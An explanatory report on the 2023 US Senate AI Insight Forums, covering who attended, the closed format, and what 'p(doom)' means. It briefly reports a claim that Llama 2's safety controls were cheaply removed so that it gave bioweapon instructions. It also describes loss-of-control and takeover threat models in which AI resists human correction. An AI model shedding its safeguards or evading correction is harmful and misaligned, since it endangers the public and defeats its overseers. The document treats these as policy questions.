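# The 2023 Senate AI Insight Forums and the p(doom) question

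## What were the AI Insight Forums, and what does p(doom) mean?

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed meetings on artificial intelligence that four United States senators held for their colleagues between 13 September and 6 December 2023. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, convened them with a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four senators counted more than 150 participating experts from AI companies, universities, trade unions and advocacy groups. In May 2024, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, they published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page "roadmap" of policies for Senate committees to consider.

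The eighth forum dealt with catastrophic risks, and Schumer opened it by asking the participants for their "p(doom)". The term means the probability a person assigns to AI leading to an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a loss from which humanity never recovers. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record for the website Tech Policy Press, reports his question. Miller relied on interviews with participants and on official statements because the hosts did not admit reporters.

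### Why the Senate turned to AI in 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (Halpern, 2023) reports that it had a million users within five days and 100 million monthly users within two months. Google soon released its own chatbot, and Microsoft built OpenAI's model into its search engine. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model.

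That same month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed it, and Miller put the total at nearly 34,000 by December. Among the lead signers, Elon Musk later attended the first forum, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio took part in the eighth.

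Then, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no particular measure, which probably made it easier to sign. More than 350 people signed, Goudarzi reported. The statement was news because the signers included people who ran the companies building the technology, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, also signed.

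Schumer had announced a legislative push on AI in April, according to CIO Dive, and said he had spent months talking with over 100 developers, executives, scientists and advocates. On 21 June he gave a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The prepared text, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, sets out a list of aims for legislation and a procedure for achieving them.

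Schumer called his aims SAFE Innovation. Innovation was the "north star", and SAFE stood for Security, Accountability, Foundations and Explainability. Security covered hostile states and criminal groups using AI, as well as workers losing their jobs to it. Accountability covered racial bias in hiring, companies that track children or exploit people with addictions, and payment for writers and musicians whose work others use. Foundations meant democracy, especially elections, which he feared fabricated footage and mass-produced chatbot persuasion could discredit as early as 2024. Explainability meant that ordinary users should be able to find out, in simple terms, why a system gave one answer rather than another. He thought this was perhaps the hardest of the four, because even experts often cannot tell.

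None of the four letters stands for the danger discussed at the eighth forum. Schumer did mention "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether", at the end of a list that began with job losses and misinformation, and he named "doomsday scenarios" as one of ten topics for the forums. Otherwise the framework is mostly about what people might do with AI. He also rejected the idea behind the March letter, without mentioning the letter. He told his audience that some people would rather go no further with AI, but that the AI revolution was going to happen "with us or without us".

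### A forum instead of a hearing

At an ordinary Senate hearing, witnesses called by a committee read opening statements, and then senators take turns questioning them for five minutes each. The public can usually watch. Schumer argued in the June speech that this would not produce good AI policy, because each senator would use the five minutes on a different issue and the technology would have changed by the time Congress acted. In Axios's summary (2023), he thought hearings were too slow and the wrong format.

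He also gave a reason that seems stronger than the complaint about speed. Congress had a long record to work from on labor, health care or defense but almost none on AI, and he said even the experts were not sure which questions lawmakers should ask. A procedure built around senators' questions works badly when senators do not yet know what to ask, so the experts would mostly question one another. At a July event in New York covered by VentureBeat, Schumer described the plan as having the best people "talking to one another and answering questions" while senators and their staffs "just listen". The four hosts later added that AI does not fall neatly under any single committee's jurisdiction.

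Senate committees kept holding hearings on AI throughout the forums, so VentureBeat went too far in describing the forums as taking the place of hearings. A Judiciary subcommittee held one on 12 September, the day before the first forum. Schumer had promised in June that the forums would not replace the committees' work. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, his prepared text for 13 September, he said that senators would listen and learn, and the committees would then lead the way. The forums had no power to amend or pass anything.

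The hosts chose each forum's subject, invited the participants and moderated. Any senator could attend, as could relevant staff. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, which lasted about six hours by Miller's estimate, but they were not free to ask questions. The second forum lasted three hours. The fourth lasted two hours and had sixteen participants, some of whom felt rushed. The eighth also lasted two hours, with one hour for risks and one for remedies.

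The forums were closed to the press and the public, which drew criticism from inside and outside the Senate. Tech Policy Press could publish a full transcript of the Judiciary subcommittee's 12 September hearing, but no transcript of the forums has appeared. Schumer's office released some of his prepared remarks, and the hosts attached to their roadmap a list of participants with links to their written statements. What participants said in the room may differ from what they submitted for senators to read, so outsiders depend on participants' later comments to reporters and on the senators' summaries for an account of the discussion.

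The nine sessions took place on six days, seven of them in the five weeks from 1 November to 6 December. The dates below come from Miller, and all the subjects except the eighth follow the hosts' list.

| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Inaugural forum |
| 2 | 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI |
| 3 | 1 November | AI and the workforce |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses of AI |
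| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright |
| 8 | 6 December | Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios |
| 9 | 6 December | National security |

The table gives the eighth forum's title as of December 2023, which mentioned doomsday scenarios. Five months later, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap listed the forum as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". In June 2023, Schumer had grouped alignment with transparency and explainability, as if it were a question of understanding what a system does. By December, it shared a session with doomsday scenarios.

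### Where "p(doom)" came from

In probability theory, P(A) is the probability of an event A, so p(doom) is the probability of doom. The earliest known use of the term appears to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and the risks of AI. Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that they might be seeking attention.

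For more than a decade, the expression was used mostly by that community and AI researchers close to it. It spread after GPT-4. Eisikovits (2023), in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, wrote in July that executives and safety researchers had been offering such predictions "for the past few months". On 6 December, the day of the eighth forum, The New York Times ran a column calling p(doom) Silicon Valley's grim new metric.

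Stating a p(doom) means estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is, rather than only agreeing that one is possible. Fortune (2023) had reported in May on a Stanford survey in which 36% of AI and computer science researchers agreed that handing important decisions to advanced AI could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe". A person could agree with that statement whether they thought the chance was one in two or one in a million.

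The general public learned the term even later. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, and it drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how differently the figures sound inside and outside the field. Among researchers, "10%" can express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most other people hear a safety warning that would keep them from boarding a plane.

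### What counts as doom

People use several technical terms to explain their p(doom) figures. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. *Misuse* means that people use AI to do harm, for example to make a pathogen.

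The last two are the broad routes to catastrophe that experts worry about, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained, and they call for different precautions. Perfect alignment would not prevent misuse by a developer with bad intentions, because the system would do what the developer wanted. Keeping a dangerous model away from criminals does little if the model itself escapes control. A p(doom) usually combines the two risks, so the number alone does not show which one the speaker has in mind.

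It does not show the event or the deadline either. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a January 2024 essay, Isaac King listed several meanings people give p(doom): that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that everyone dies shortly after AGI arrives, or that everyone dies shortly after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives. He thought there were about ten more. King worries about these risks himself, and he wanted others who do to drop the term.

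An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose three people at one table each answer "10%".

- The first means that AI will have killed everyone by 2100.
- The second means that at some point, with no deadline, people will permanently lose the power to decide their own future. They may go on living, perhaps comfortably.
- The third means that disaster follows *if* somebody builds AGI, and thinks there is only an even chance that anybody ever will.

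The third answer is a conditional probability, and a listener who wants to set it beside the others has to convert it first:

P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom given AGI) = 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05

That person's overall figure is therefore 5%, leaving aside any disaster from AI that falls short of AGI. The second person might say 1% if asked only about extinction by 2100. So three people can give the same answer and hold quite different opinions, while a person who says 5% and a person who says 10% may disagree only about how to read the question.

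Real figures differ in this way too. In 2026, Axios set several side by side. Hinton put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, with no date given. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put it at more than 10% within the next decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which might include many outcomes other than extinction.

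One person can also give different figures for different outcomes. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. He put the wider possibility that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%. The Independent used the 50% figure in its headline.

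## Who was invited, and who was shut out?

Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, counted 165 places for participants across the nine forums, and the lists that Miller compiled add up to the same total. Four people on those lists came to two forums each, although Miller wrote that only two speakers came to more than one. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alex Karp of the software company Palantir and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association all came to the first and ninth forums. Amanda Ballantyne, who directs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, came to the second and eighth. Miller's lists therefore contain 161 different people.

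The appendix to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap lists 31 people for the first forum instead of 22. Each of the nine extra people worked for the same organization as one of the 22, as Nick Clegg did with Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. They were probably deputies, since Seddiq reported beforehand in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* that all 22 would attend the morning session and some executives would send a deputy in the afternoon. One of the nine, Ylli Bajraktari, ran the policy group that Schmidt chaired, and he also came to the second forum. Counting him, the full appendix includes five repeat guests and 169 different people.

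Organizations came back more often than individuals did. Microsoft had somebody at four of the nine forums. Google, the AFL-CIO and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, each had somebody at three.

### The balance between companies and everyone else

Most complaints about balance concerned the first forum. Miller put the share of participants from high-profile technology companies at around 60%, and The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22. The list that CDIA took from news accounts has only twelve people who ran or had founded technology companies, and two of them, Schmidt and Bill Gates, no longer held their old posts. The other ten were three union leaders, the heads of two civil rights groups and two trade associations (for film studios and aerospace),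 and three researchers or advocates who work on the harms of technology. Lazzaro's statement that only powerful technology executives attended is therefore wrong, though the executives were a majority.

Later forums were more balanced. Among the 108 participants in the first six, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. Civil society here includes trade unions, civil rights groups, and think tanks as far apart politically as the Center for American Progress and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Five of the fifteen participants in the third forum, on the workforce, came from unions. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who took part in the fourth, told Miller she had been unhappy with the balance of the first forum, perhaps the most visible, and was glad that the later ones had more diverse voices.

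The ninth forum, on national security, tilted back toward industry, and Miller thought it was perhaps the least balanced of all. Its 21 participants included people from two civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, and from one union, the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers. *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, also lists the heads of Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI, Scale AI and Booz Allen Hamilton, all of which sell to the military. According to Miller, there was little discussion of whether the government should buy more military AI.

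### The seventeen participants in the eighth forum

Schumer asked for p(doom) at the eighth forum, so who attended matters more here than for the other forums. The table groups the participants by employer. The third column shows whether a person's main job gave them a commercial stake in AI, and the last gives any view on extreme risk that Miller reported. A dash means Miller reported none, though the person may well have published one elsewhere.

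| Participant | Post in December 2023 | Commercial stake | View of extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | Co-founder, Anthropic | Yes | – |
| Aleksander Mądry | Head of preparedness, OpenAI | Yes | – |
| Robert Playter | Chief executive, Boston Dynamics (robots) | Yes | – |
| Vijay Balasubramaniyan | Chief executive, Pindrop (voice security) | Yes | – |
| Martin Casado | General partner, Andreessen Horowitz (venture capital) | Yes, as an investor | – |
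| Andrew Ng | Managing general partner, AI Fund (start-up investment) | Yes, as an investor | – |
| Rocco Casagrande | Executive chairman, Gryphon Scientific (biosecurity consultancy) | Unclear | – |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, University of Montreal | None apparent | Signed the March letter asking for a pause |
| Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | None apparent | Signed the March letter asking for a pause |
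| Renée Cummings | Assistant professor, University of Virginia | None apparent | – |
| Alexander Titus | Principal scientist, University of Southern California | None apparent | – |
| Huey-Meei Chang | China specialist, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | None apparent | – |
| Malo Bourgon | Chief executive, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (nonprofit on AI risk) | None apparent | Finds the probability unacceptably high |
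| Janet Haven | Executive director, Data & Society (research institute) | None apparent | – |
| Okezue Bell | President, Fidutam (advocacy group) | None apparent | Thinks near-term harms could grow into existential ones |
| Hodan Omaar | Senior policy analyst, ITIF | None apparent | Likens it to other hypothetical, unproven risks |
| Amanda Ballantyne | Director, AFL-CIO Technology Institute | None apparent | – |

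Six of the seventeen worked for or invested in companies that sell AI products. Casagrande also came from business, but his biosecurity consultancy may get more work if people worry about AI and pathogens. The other ten came from universities, nonprofits, a think tank and a labor federation. Employers are only a rough guide to financial interests, because professors can advise companies and think tanks take donations.

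Russell told Miller he was "a little surprised" that the senators had invited people with a vested interest in denying extreme risk to a discussion of it, and said that the answers had largely followed financial interest. But a commercial stake does not determine a person's view. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement in May, and Mądry's job there was to prepare for severe risks from the company's own models. A session on the dangers of the most advanced systems would also have been odd without anyone who built them.

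The hosts placed some guests who worried about extreme risk in forums before the eighth. Max Tegmark, president of the institute that published the March letter, attended the second forum, on innovation. So did Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who fiercely opposes AI regulation.

Written statements exist for sixteen of the seventeen. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists fifteen, and the roadmap's appendix links to one from Chang. Neither includes a statement from Ballantyne for that day.

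### Which senators came

Schumer told reporters that more than 60 senators attended the morning session of the first forum (Axios, 2023). FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer’s first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators* gave the same figure as Miller, more than 65.

No later forum seems to have drawn nearly as many senators as the first. A reporter saw Elizabeth Warren, J.D. Vance and John Hickenlooper, among others, going into the second. For the fifth and sixth forums, both held on 8 November, Miller names eleven senators, apart from the hosts, who attended part of at least one. Miller names five senators for the seventh forum, two for the eighth (Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, both Democrats) and five for the ninth, held later the same day as the eighth.

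Apart from Rounds and Young, the only Republican on any of these lists from 8 November onward is Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who came to the ninth forum. Young said in late November that he had found less disagreement about the government's role than he had expected, but this may be because the senators who disagreed most stayed away.

The lists probably miss some people. Mike Capps, head of the AI company Howso, took part in the seventh forum and told Lazzaro that many senators who weren't participating had dropped in to listen. He also saw around 80 congressional staffers taking notes. Miller described the room at the eighth forum as more crowded than usual with guests and staff. The staff's attendance could matter more than a senator's brief visit, because staff do much of the drafting of bills.

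Still, two-thirds of the Senate attended the forum where technology executives were the majority, while far fewer senators came to the sessions with more union officials, academics and civil rights advocates.

### Closed doors and silent senators

At the first forum, each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choosing, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion, Fortune (2023) reported. The other senators could not ask questions or make remarks, according to Axios (2023). Reporters could enter only at the very beginning. One of them, Claudia Grisales, told Connecticut Public (2023) that she saw a long table of panelists facing rows of seats where the senators would listen.

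Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, a member of Schumer's own leadership team, was the best-known critic. She objected to the secrecy and the ban on questions, complaining that technology billionaires wanted to lobby "behind closed doors with no questions asked" (Tech Brew, 2023). In the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), she argued that billionaires who wanted rules to protect their near-monopolies could lobby for them in public. She said the Senate already had hearings for that purpose, where witnesses sometimes testify under oath.

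The day before the forum, Warren had called for an investigation into claims that Elon Musk had limited the Ukrainian military's access to his Starlink satellite service. Musk was one of the 22, but she told reporters she had not been able to confront him about it, according to Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators to debate* (2023).

Several Republicans objected too. Josh Hawley of Missouri told the Washington Examiner that technology companies had used the same approach with social media, offering to tell lawmakers how to write rules that would benefit the companies. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina stayed away and compared the forum to legislators meeting beer distributors to solve problems with alcohol, according to Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023). Marco Rubio of Florida did not attend either.

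Rounds gave the hosts' main defense of the closed doors, saying they would prevent "grandstanding" in front of cameras and let senators feel comfortable asking about a subject they might not know well. The remark appears in NBC News Clone's *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News report, so it deserves some caution. His point about grandstanding is reasonable, but most senators hardly needed privacy to ask questions at the first forum, because they could submit them only in writing, according to the same report.

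Capps, who took part in the seventh forum, gave a better defense. He told Lazzaro that nobody there was trying to produce a partisan moment for television, that the senators asked strong, well-informed questions, and that the only arguments he saw were between panelists. He was describing only one session, and as a participant he had more reason than most to think it worthwhile. But his account suggests that the later forums were less like lectures than the first.

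Other senators thought the criticism was overdone. Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a frequent critic of large corporations, told the Washington Examiner that bringing people together to exchange ideas was fine. Ted Cruz of Texas said that senators should hear from everybody involved and could still make up their own minds. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who had led the Judiciary subcommittee's hearing the day before, pointed out that several executives, including leaders of Microsoft and OpenAI, had testified before his subcommittee. That partly answers Warren's complaint about questions, because senators could examine at least some of the same companies in public, but it doesn't address the secrecy of the forums.

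According to Axios, Schumer told reporters after the first forum that future ones could be open to the public. All of them stayed closed, but all four hosts spoke to reporters after the last two, Axios reported in *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

### Who was missing, and who should not have been there

Some participants had doubts about the first guest list. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, posted that it "might not be the most representative and inclusive list", Seddiq reported. The digital rights group Fight for the Future wanted more Black, brown, disabled and queer human rights organizations.

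Schumer responded in a Senate speech the day before the forum that he had "a balanced and diverse group at the table", with ethicists, academics, labor and civil rights groups as well as technology companies. Young called the criticism "unhelpful" and asked Warren and Hawley to say who was missing. Rounds said the guests competed with one another and held different views. He had a point, since IBM's chief executive planned to argue against a licensing system for AI because it would favor large, established companies. But rivals can still share an interest in light regulation. Hawley dismissed the guests who weren't executives as being there to make a meeting of rich executives look better.

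Artists made two different complaints. Before the first forum, more than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Schumer that companies made up most of the conversation. Creative Commons, the nonprofit that organized the letter, noted that the hosts had invited the Motion Picture Association and the Writers Guild but no artist who worked with these tools. After the second forum, the filmmaker Justine Bateman, who saw AI as a threat to artists' livelihoods, pointed out that only one of the 43 participants so far, Writers Guild of America West president Meredith Stiehm, had been an artist.

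Schumer's general assurance about balance is the closest anyone came to answering this point. The seventh forum, on copyright, included the musician Rick Beato and officials from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and from IATSE, which represents film and television crews. But people who make art for a living filled very few of the 165 places.

Fight for the Future (2023) objected to the hosts inviting Clearview AI at all. Clearview sells police forces a facial recognition system built on images it scraped from the internet, and it has faced legal challenges in several countries. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, took part in the fourth forum on 1 November. In a statement that day, Fight for the Future said this was "like inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety". The group thought Congress should pass laws to put such companies out of business.

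In his written statement, *AI Insight Forum*, Ton-That (2023) defended Clearview's facial recognition as a tool for investigating crimes after they happen, not for live surveillance. He also cited its use by Ukrainian agencies, in freeing wrongly convicted prisoners and in rescuing exploited children, according to Biometric Update's *AI Insight Forum draws flak with Clearview invitation*. Several attendees told Miller that Ton-That got a notable amount of speaking time, partly because the format let people speak more freely than at a hearing. A labor leader replied that employers and authorities had also used facial recognition to watch workers and identify protesters.

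The hosts do not appear to have publicly defended inviting Clearview. Their roadmap describes a general aim of letting experts challenge one another candidly, and the exchange over facial recognition fit that aim. Critics of Clearview would say that the company gained standing just by attending. Less than three weeks later, Massachusetts senator Ed Markey wrote to Ton-That, raising serious concerns about Clearview's collection of biometric data and urging the company to think about privacy if it was serious about taking part in Congress's work on AI (Markey, 2023).

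### How the hosts chose their guests

The hosts published their aim of including three groups in each forum: companies that develop or use AI, from start-ups to established firms; suppliers of the hardware and software that AI depends on; and academia and civil society, from researchers to unions and civil rights leaders. They did not always achieve this. Nvidia and Micron came to the first and second forums, but no chip company attended the eighth.

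Schumer's office seems to have done much of the organizing. In August, it announced the confirmed guests for the first forum, as FedScoop reported, and it gave Axios (2023) details of the second forum eleven days beforehand. Rounds defended the first guest list, crediting Schumer with casting a wide net.

The hosts have not explained who proposed guests, whether each of the four senators had a share of the places, or whether companies and advocacy groups could request a place. The published lists name only the people who came, so they do not show whom the hosts passed over or who declined.

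Biometric Update, citing an earlier list from FedScoop, named JPMorgan, Visa and SAG-AFTRA among the organizations in the third forum. None of the three is on Miller's list for that session or in the roadmap's appendix. SAG-AFTRA came to the seventh forum instead, but JPMorgan and Visa are not listed for any of the nine.

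## Which futures were discussed at the other eight forums?

At the first forum, senators heard that AI might wipe out humanity, almost three months before they gave the subject its own session. Participants also discussed feeding the hungry, curing cancer, job losses and the risk of trusting unreliable software with medical questions. Later forums covered several of these topics at length.

### The first forum: a show of hands and a chance "above zero"

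The best-known moment of the first forum is a show of hands that Schumer described to reporters that day. According to the transcript, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*, he said everyone present had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI.

This committed nobody to much, because a role in regulation could mean anything from a few rules on labeling to a license for every powerful model. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, reported from attendees that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licenses that other companies favored. The senators' accounts also differed. Schumer told reporters that some participants wanted a new agency and others preferred existing ones. Fung, in *Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg meeting in Washington*,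 reported that Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said "there was no discussion" of a new agency. The two senators may have been describing different parts of the six-hour day.

Elon Musk gave something close to a p(doom) as he left. Mediaite's *‘Is AI Going To Kill Us All?!’* reports that a Fox reporter shouted a question about whether AI was going to kill everyone, and Musk answered that he hoped not. He then said there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all", though he thought it was low. He gave no number or date, but he was clear that the event was AI killing everyone. For what Musk said inside the forum, Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, relied on one unnamed attendee. That person said Musk told senators not to worry about self-driving cars, which his own company was developing, but about far more powerful AI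 running in data centers big enough to see from space. Eric Schmidt also raised existential risks, attendees told Jalonick and O'Brien.

Schumer spent at least as much of his account on the benefits. He said Bill Gates had talked about feeding the hungry and another participant, whom he did not name, had called for $32 billion for "transformational innovation", meaning research to get the most good out of AI. He used "sustainable innovation" for work on limiting the harms, among which he included bias, job losses and "doomsday scenarios".

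Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies algorithmic bias, said afterwards that she had tried to move the discussion away from AI that works too well for its makers to control and towards AI that makes mistakes now, especially about people who are poorly represented in the data. Her example was GPT-4, which had done well on the medical school admission test. She said this did not make it fit to answer medical questions, and that somebody would have to test it for that separately. The Washington Post reported her comments, and the Press Herald republished the report.

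### An argument over open models

The same report describes the sharpest exchange of the day, between Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and Mark Zuckerberg. Meta had released its Llama 2 model for anyone to download and alter. Harris said his team had cheaply removed the model's safety controls and that the model had then given instructions for a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet. The Post cited two unnamed people familiar with the meeting, and Meta declined to comment. In *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*, an episode of their own podcast, Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin later discussed criticizing the model in front of Zuckerberg, so the criticism itself does not rest on unnamed sources alone.

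Zuckerberg's reply raises the fair question of whether the model helps an attacker more than a search engine does. Answering it would require comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet, which Harris's demonstration did not do. But Zuckerberg had not shown that the model adds nothing.

In his opening statement, which Meta published as *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) gave four reasons for open release: American companies would set the world's technical standard, Meta could build in safeguards, outside programmers would find and fix flaws, and smaller businesses would get access. Harris's claim bears on the safeguards. Zuckerberg said Meta's cloud partners would add further filters to the systems "most people will actually use", but a person who wants a weapon can download the model and avoid those filters. Zuckerberg also said Meta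 would reconsider openness if its systems came close to superintelligence, so he did not rule out the future that worried Musk, but thought it was too far off to decide the question in 2023.

### The second forum: abundance or extinction

Two participants in the second forum had published almost opposite views of what innovation in AI would bring.

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, posted his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" eight days beforehand. The essay shows his public views that month, not necessarily what he told senators. In it, he called technology "the engine of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance", according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). He argued that because AI might save lives, slowing it down could lead to deaths. Miller thought Andreessen appeared to equate regulating AI with murder.

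In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) divided AI into narrow systems built for one task, general-purpose systems that people can control, and "uncontrollable" systems, by which he meant superintelligence. He thought the first two could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had yet conceived of, along with decades of accelerating growth. He warned that superintelligence could "even wipe out humanity" and that the leading companies were openly trying to build it.

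This answers Andreessen directly, although Tegmark did not mention him. If Tegmark is right, AI could still save most of the lives Andreessen wants it to save, even under a ban on superintelligence. If some cures need systems far beyond human ability, the ban would block those cures. Tegmark offered little evidence beyond saying that experts agreed with him. He also defined superintelligence as uncontrollable, although whether people could control it is one of the main points in dispute.

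He made five recommendations:

1. Developers of highly capable general-purpose AI, and of narrow AI for high-risk uses, should need an independent audit and a license before deployment. The developer would have to prove the system suitable, and uncontrollable AI would get no license.
2. Developers of advanced AI should meet strict cybersecurity standards, and anybody who acquires large amounts of computing power or runs a large training job should register it.
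3. A central federal authority should oversee general-purpose AI and advise other agencies.
4. Developers of advanced general-purpose systems should be liable for the harm those systems cause.
5. The government should spend more on research into AI safety, ways of measuring risk, and countermeasures.

Tegmark argued that regulation is good for business in the long run. He wrote that the United States authorized no new nuclear plants for over 30 years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and that better oversight could probably have prevented the accident. An opponent could cite the same history as a warning about how heavy regulation can become once it starts.

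The discussion in the room seems to have been milder than the documents. Participants described it to Miller as "civil" and "optimistic". Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in an interview that the tension over regulation was "very visible" but did not feel insurmountable.

### The third forum: a future with little need for workers

Schumer opened the third forum by asking whether AI would take people's jobs. In his prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (2023), he compared AI to globalization, which he said had increased wealth but eliminated millions of American jobs while Congress was "far too slow" to help.

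Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thought the comparison with earlier upheavals might fail altogether. In his written statement, *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, Korinek (2023) disputed the usual reassurance that the economy will create new jobs to replace those that machines take, as it always has. He argued that every new job is a new combination of existing human abilities, so once machines have all those abilities, they can do the new jobs too. Wages would then tend to fall toward the cost of running the AI. Some work would remain because customers prefer a person or because society decides to keep a person in charge, but he doubted there would be enough of it to hold wages up.

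He did not claim to know that this would happen. He asked senators to plan for three scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens to work | Policy Korinek proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Historical: AI develops like the steam engine or electricity | AI automates some tasks and creates new opportunities for the workers affected | Education, including in the use of AI; rules against excessive surveillance and dehumanizing conditions |
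| Baseline: AGI in 20 years | Machines reach human ability at all work tasks; growth accelerates and the labor market is upended | Fundamental reform so that people have income without work, perhaps through a universal basic income or a universal share of capital |
| Aggressive: AGI within 5 years | Machines can do all cognitive work; office jobs probably go faster than manual ones, because robots lag behind | The same reforms as for AGI in 20 years |

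Korinek gave each of his three scenarios a probability of at least 10% and called himself highly uncertain. These minimums add up to only 30%, so most of the probability is unassigned, but they imply at least a 20% chance of one of his two AGI scenarios. He called AGI in 20 years the "baseline" scenario, which suggests that he did not regard it as a remote possibility.

He thought a large basic income would be a mistake in the historical scenario, because existing welfare programs target need better and cost less. He therefore proposed a "seed UBI", a universal basic income that pays only a nominal amount at first. The government would build the payment system now, and payments would rise automatically if AI began to replace workers on a large scale. He also asked for a commission of AI experts and economists to study the scenarios, and for the Treasury and the health department to draw up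 a plan for welfare and tax reform within twelve months.

Korinek expected AGI to bring "mass impoverishment" unless there was reform. AI could work exactly as its owners want and still leave most people without an income.

Other economists at the same forum disagreed with him in writing. Strain (2023), of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called fears of technological unemployment "overblown", though he expected AI to change what workers do. ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With in the US Senate AI Insight* (2023), a participant's account published the next day, called the likely job losses "very manageable". In *Written Comments for US Senate AI Insight Workforce Forum*, Daron Acemoglu (2023) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hoped for tools that make workers more productive but thought the industry was heading for automation and surveillance, with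 more inequality and probably disappointing productivity. He wanted government to redirect the industry.

Schumer's summary obscured this disagreement. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023), he said "we can all agree" that AI presented "a very real and pressing risk to the workforce", although at least two of the fifteen participants had written roughly the opposite.

### Products that fail, companions and copied voices

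The fourth forum, on high-impact uses, dealt mainly with present-day AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Miller that some AI, such as software that judges job candidates from video, may not work for anybody. In his written statement, he suggested minimum performance requirements for AI that makes consequential decisions. Dominique Harrison, a specialist in racial equity, said in an interview that bank algorithms were not as fair as they should be, and that she had run out of time to say more.

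Schumer opened the sixth forum, on privacy and liability, by raising the worry that AI could manipulate people's emotions and replace their friends, but most of the participants' reported comments were about law. They largely agreed on the need for privacy rules and argued over who should pay when one company supplies the data, another builds the model and a third sells the product.

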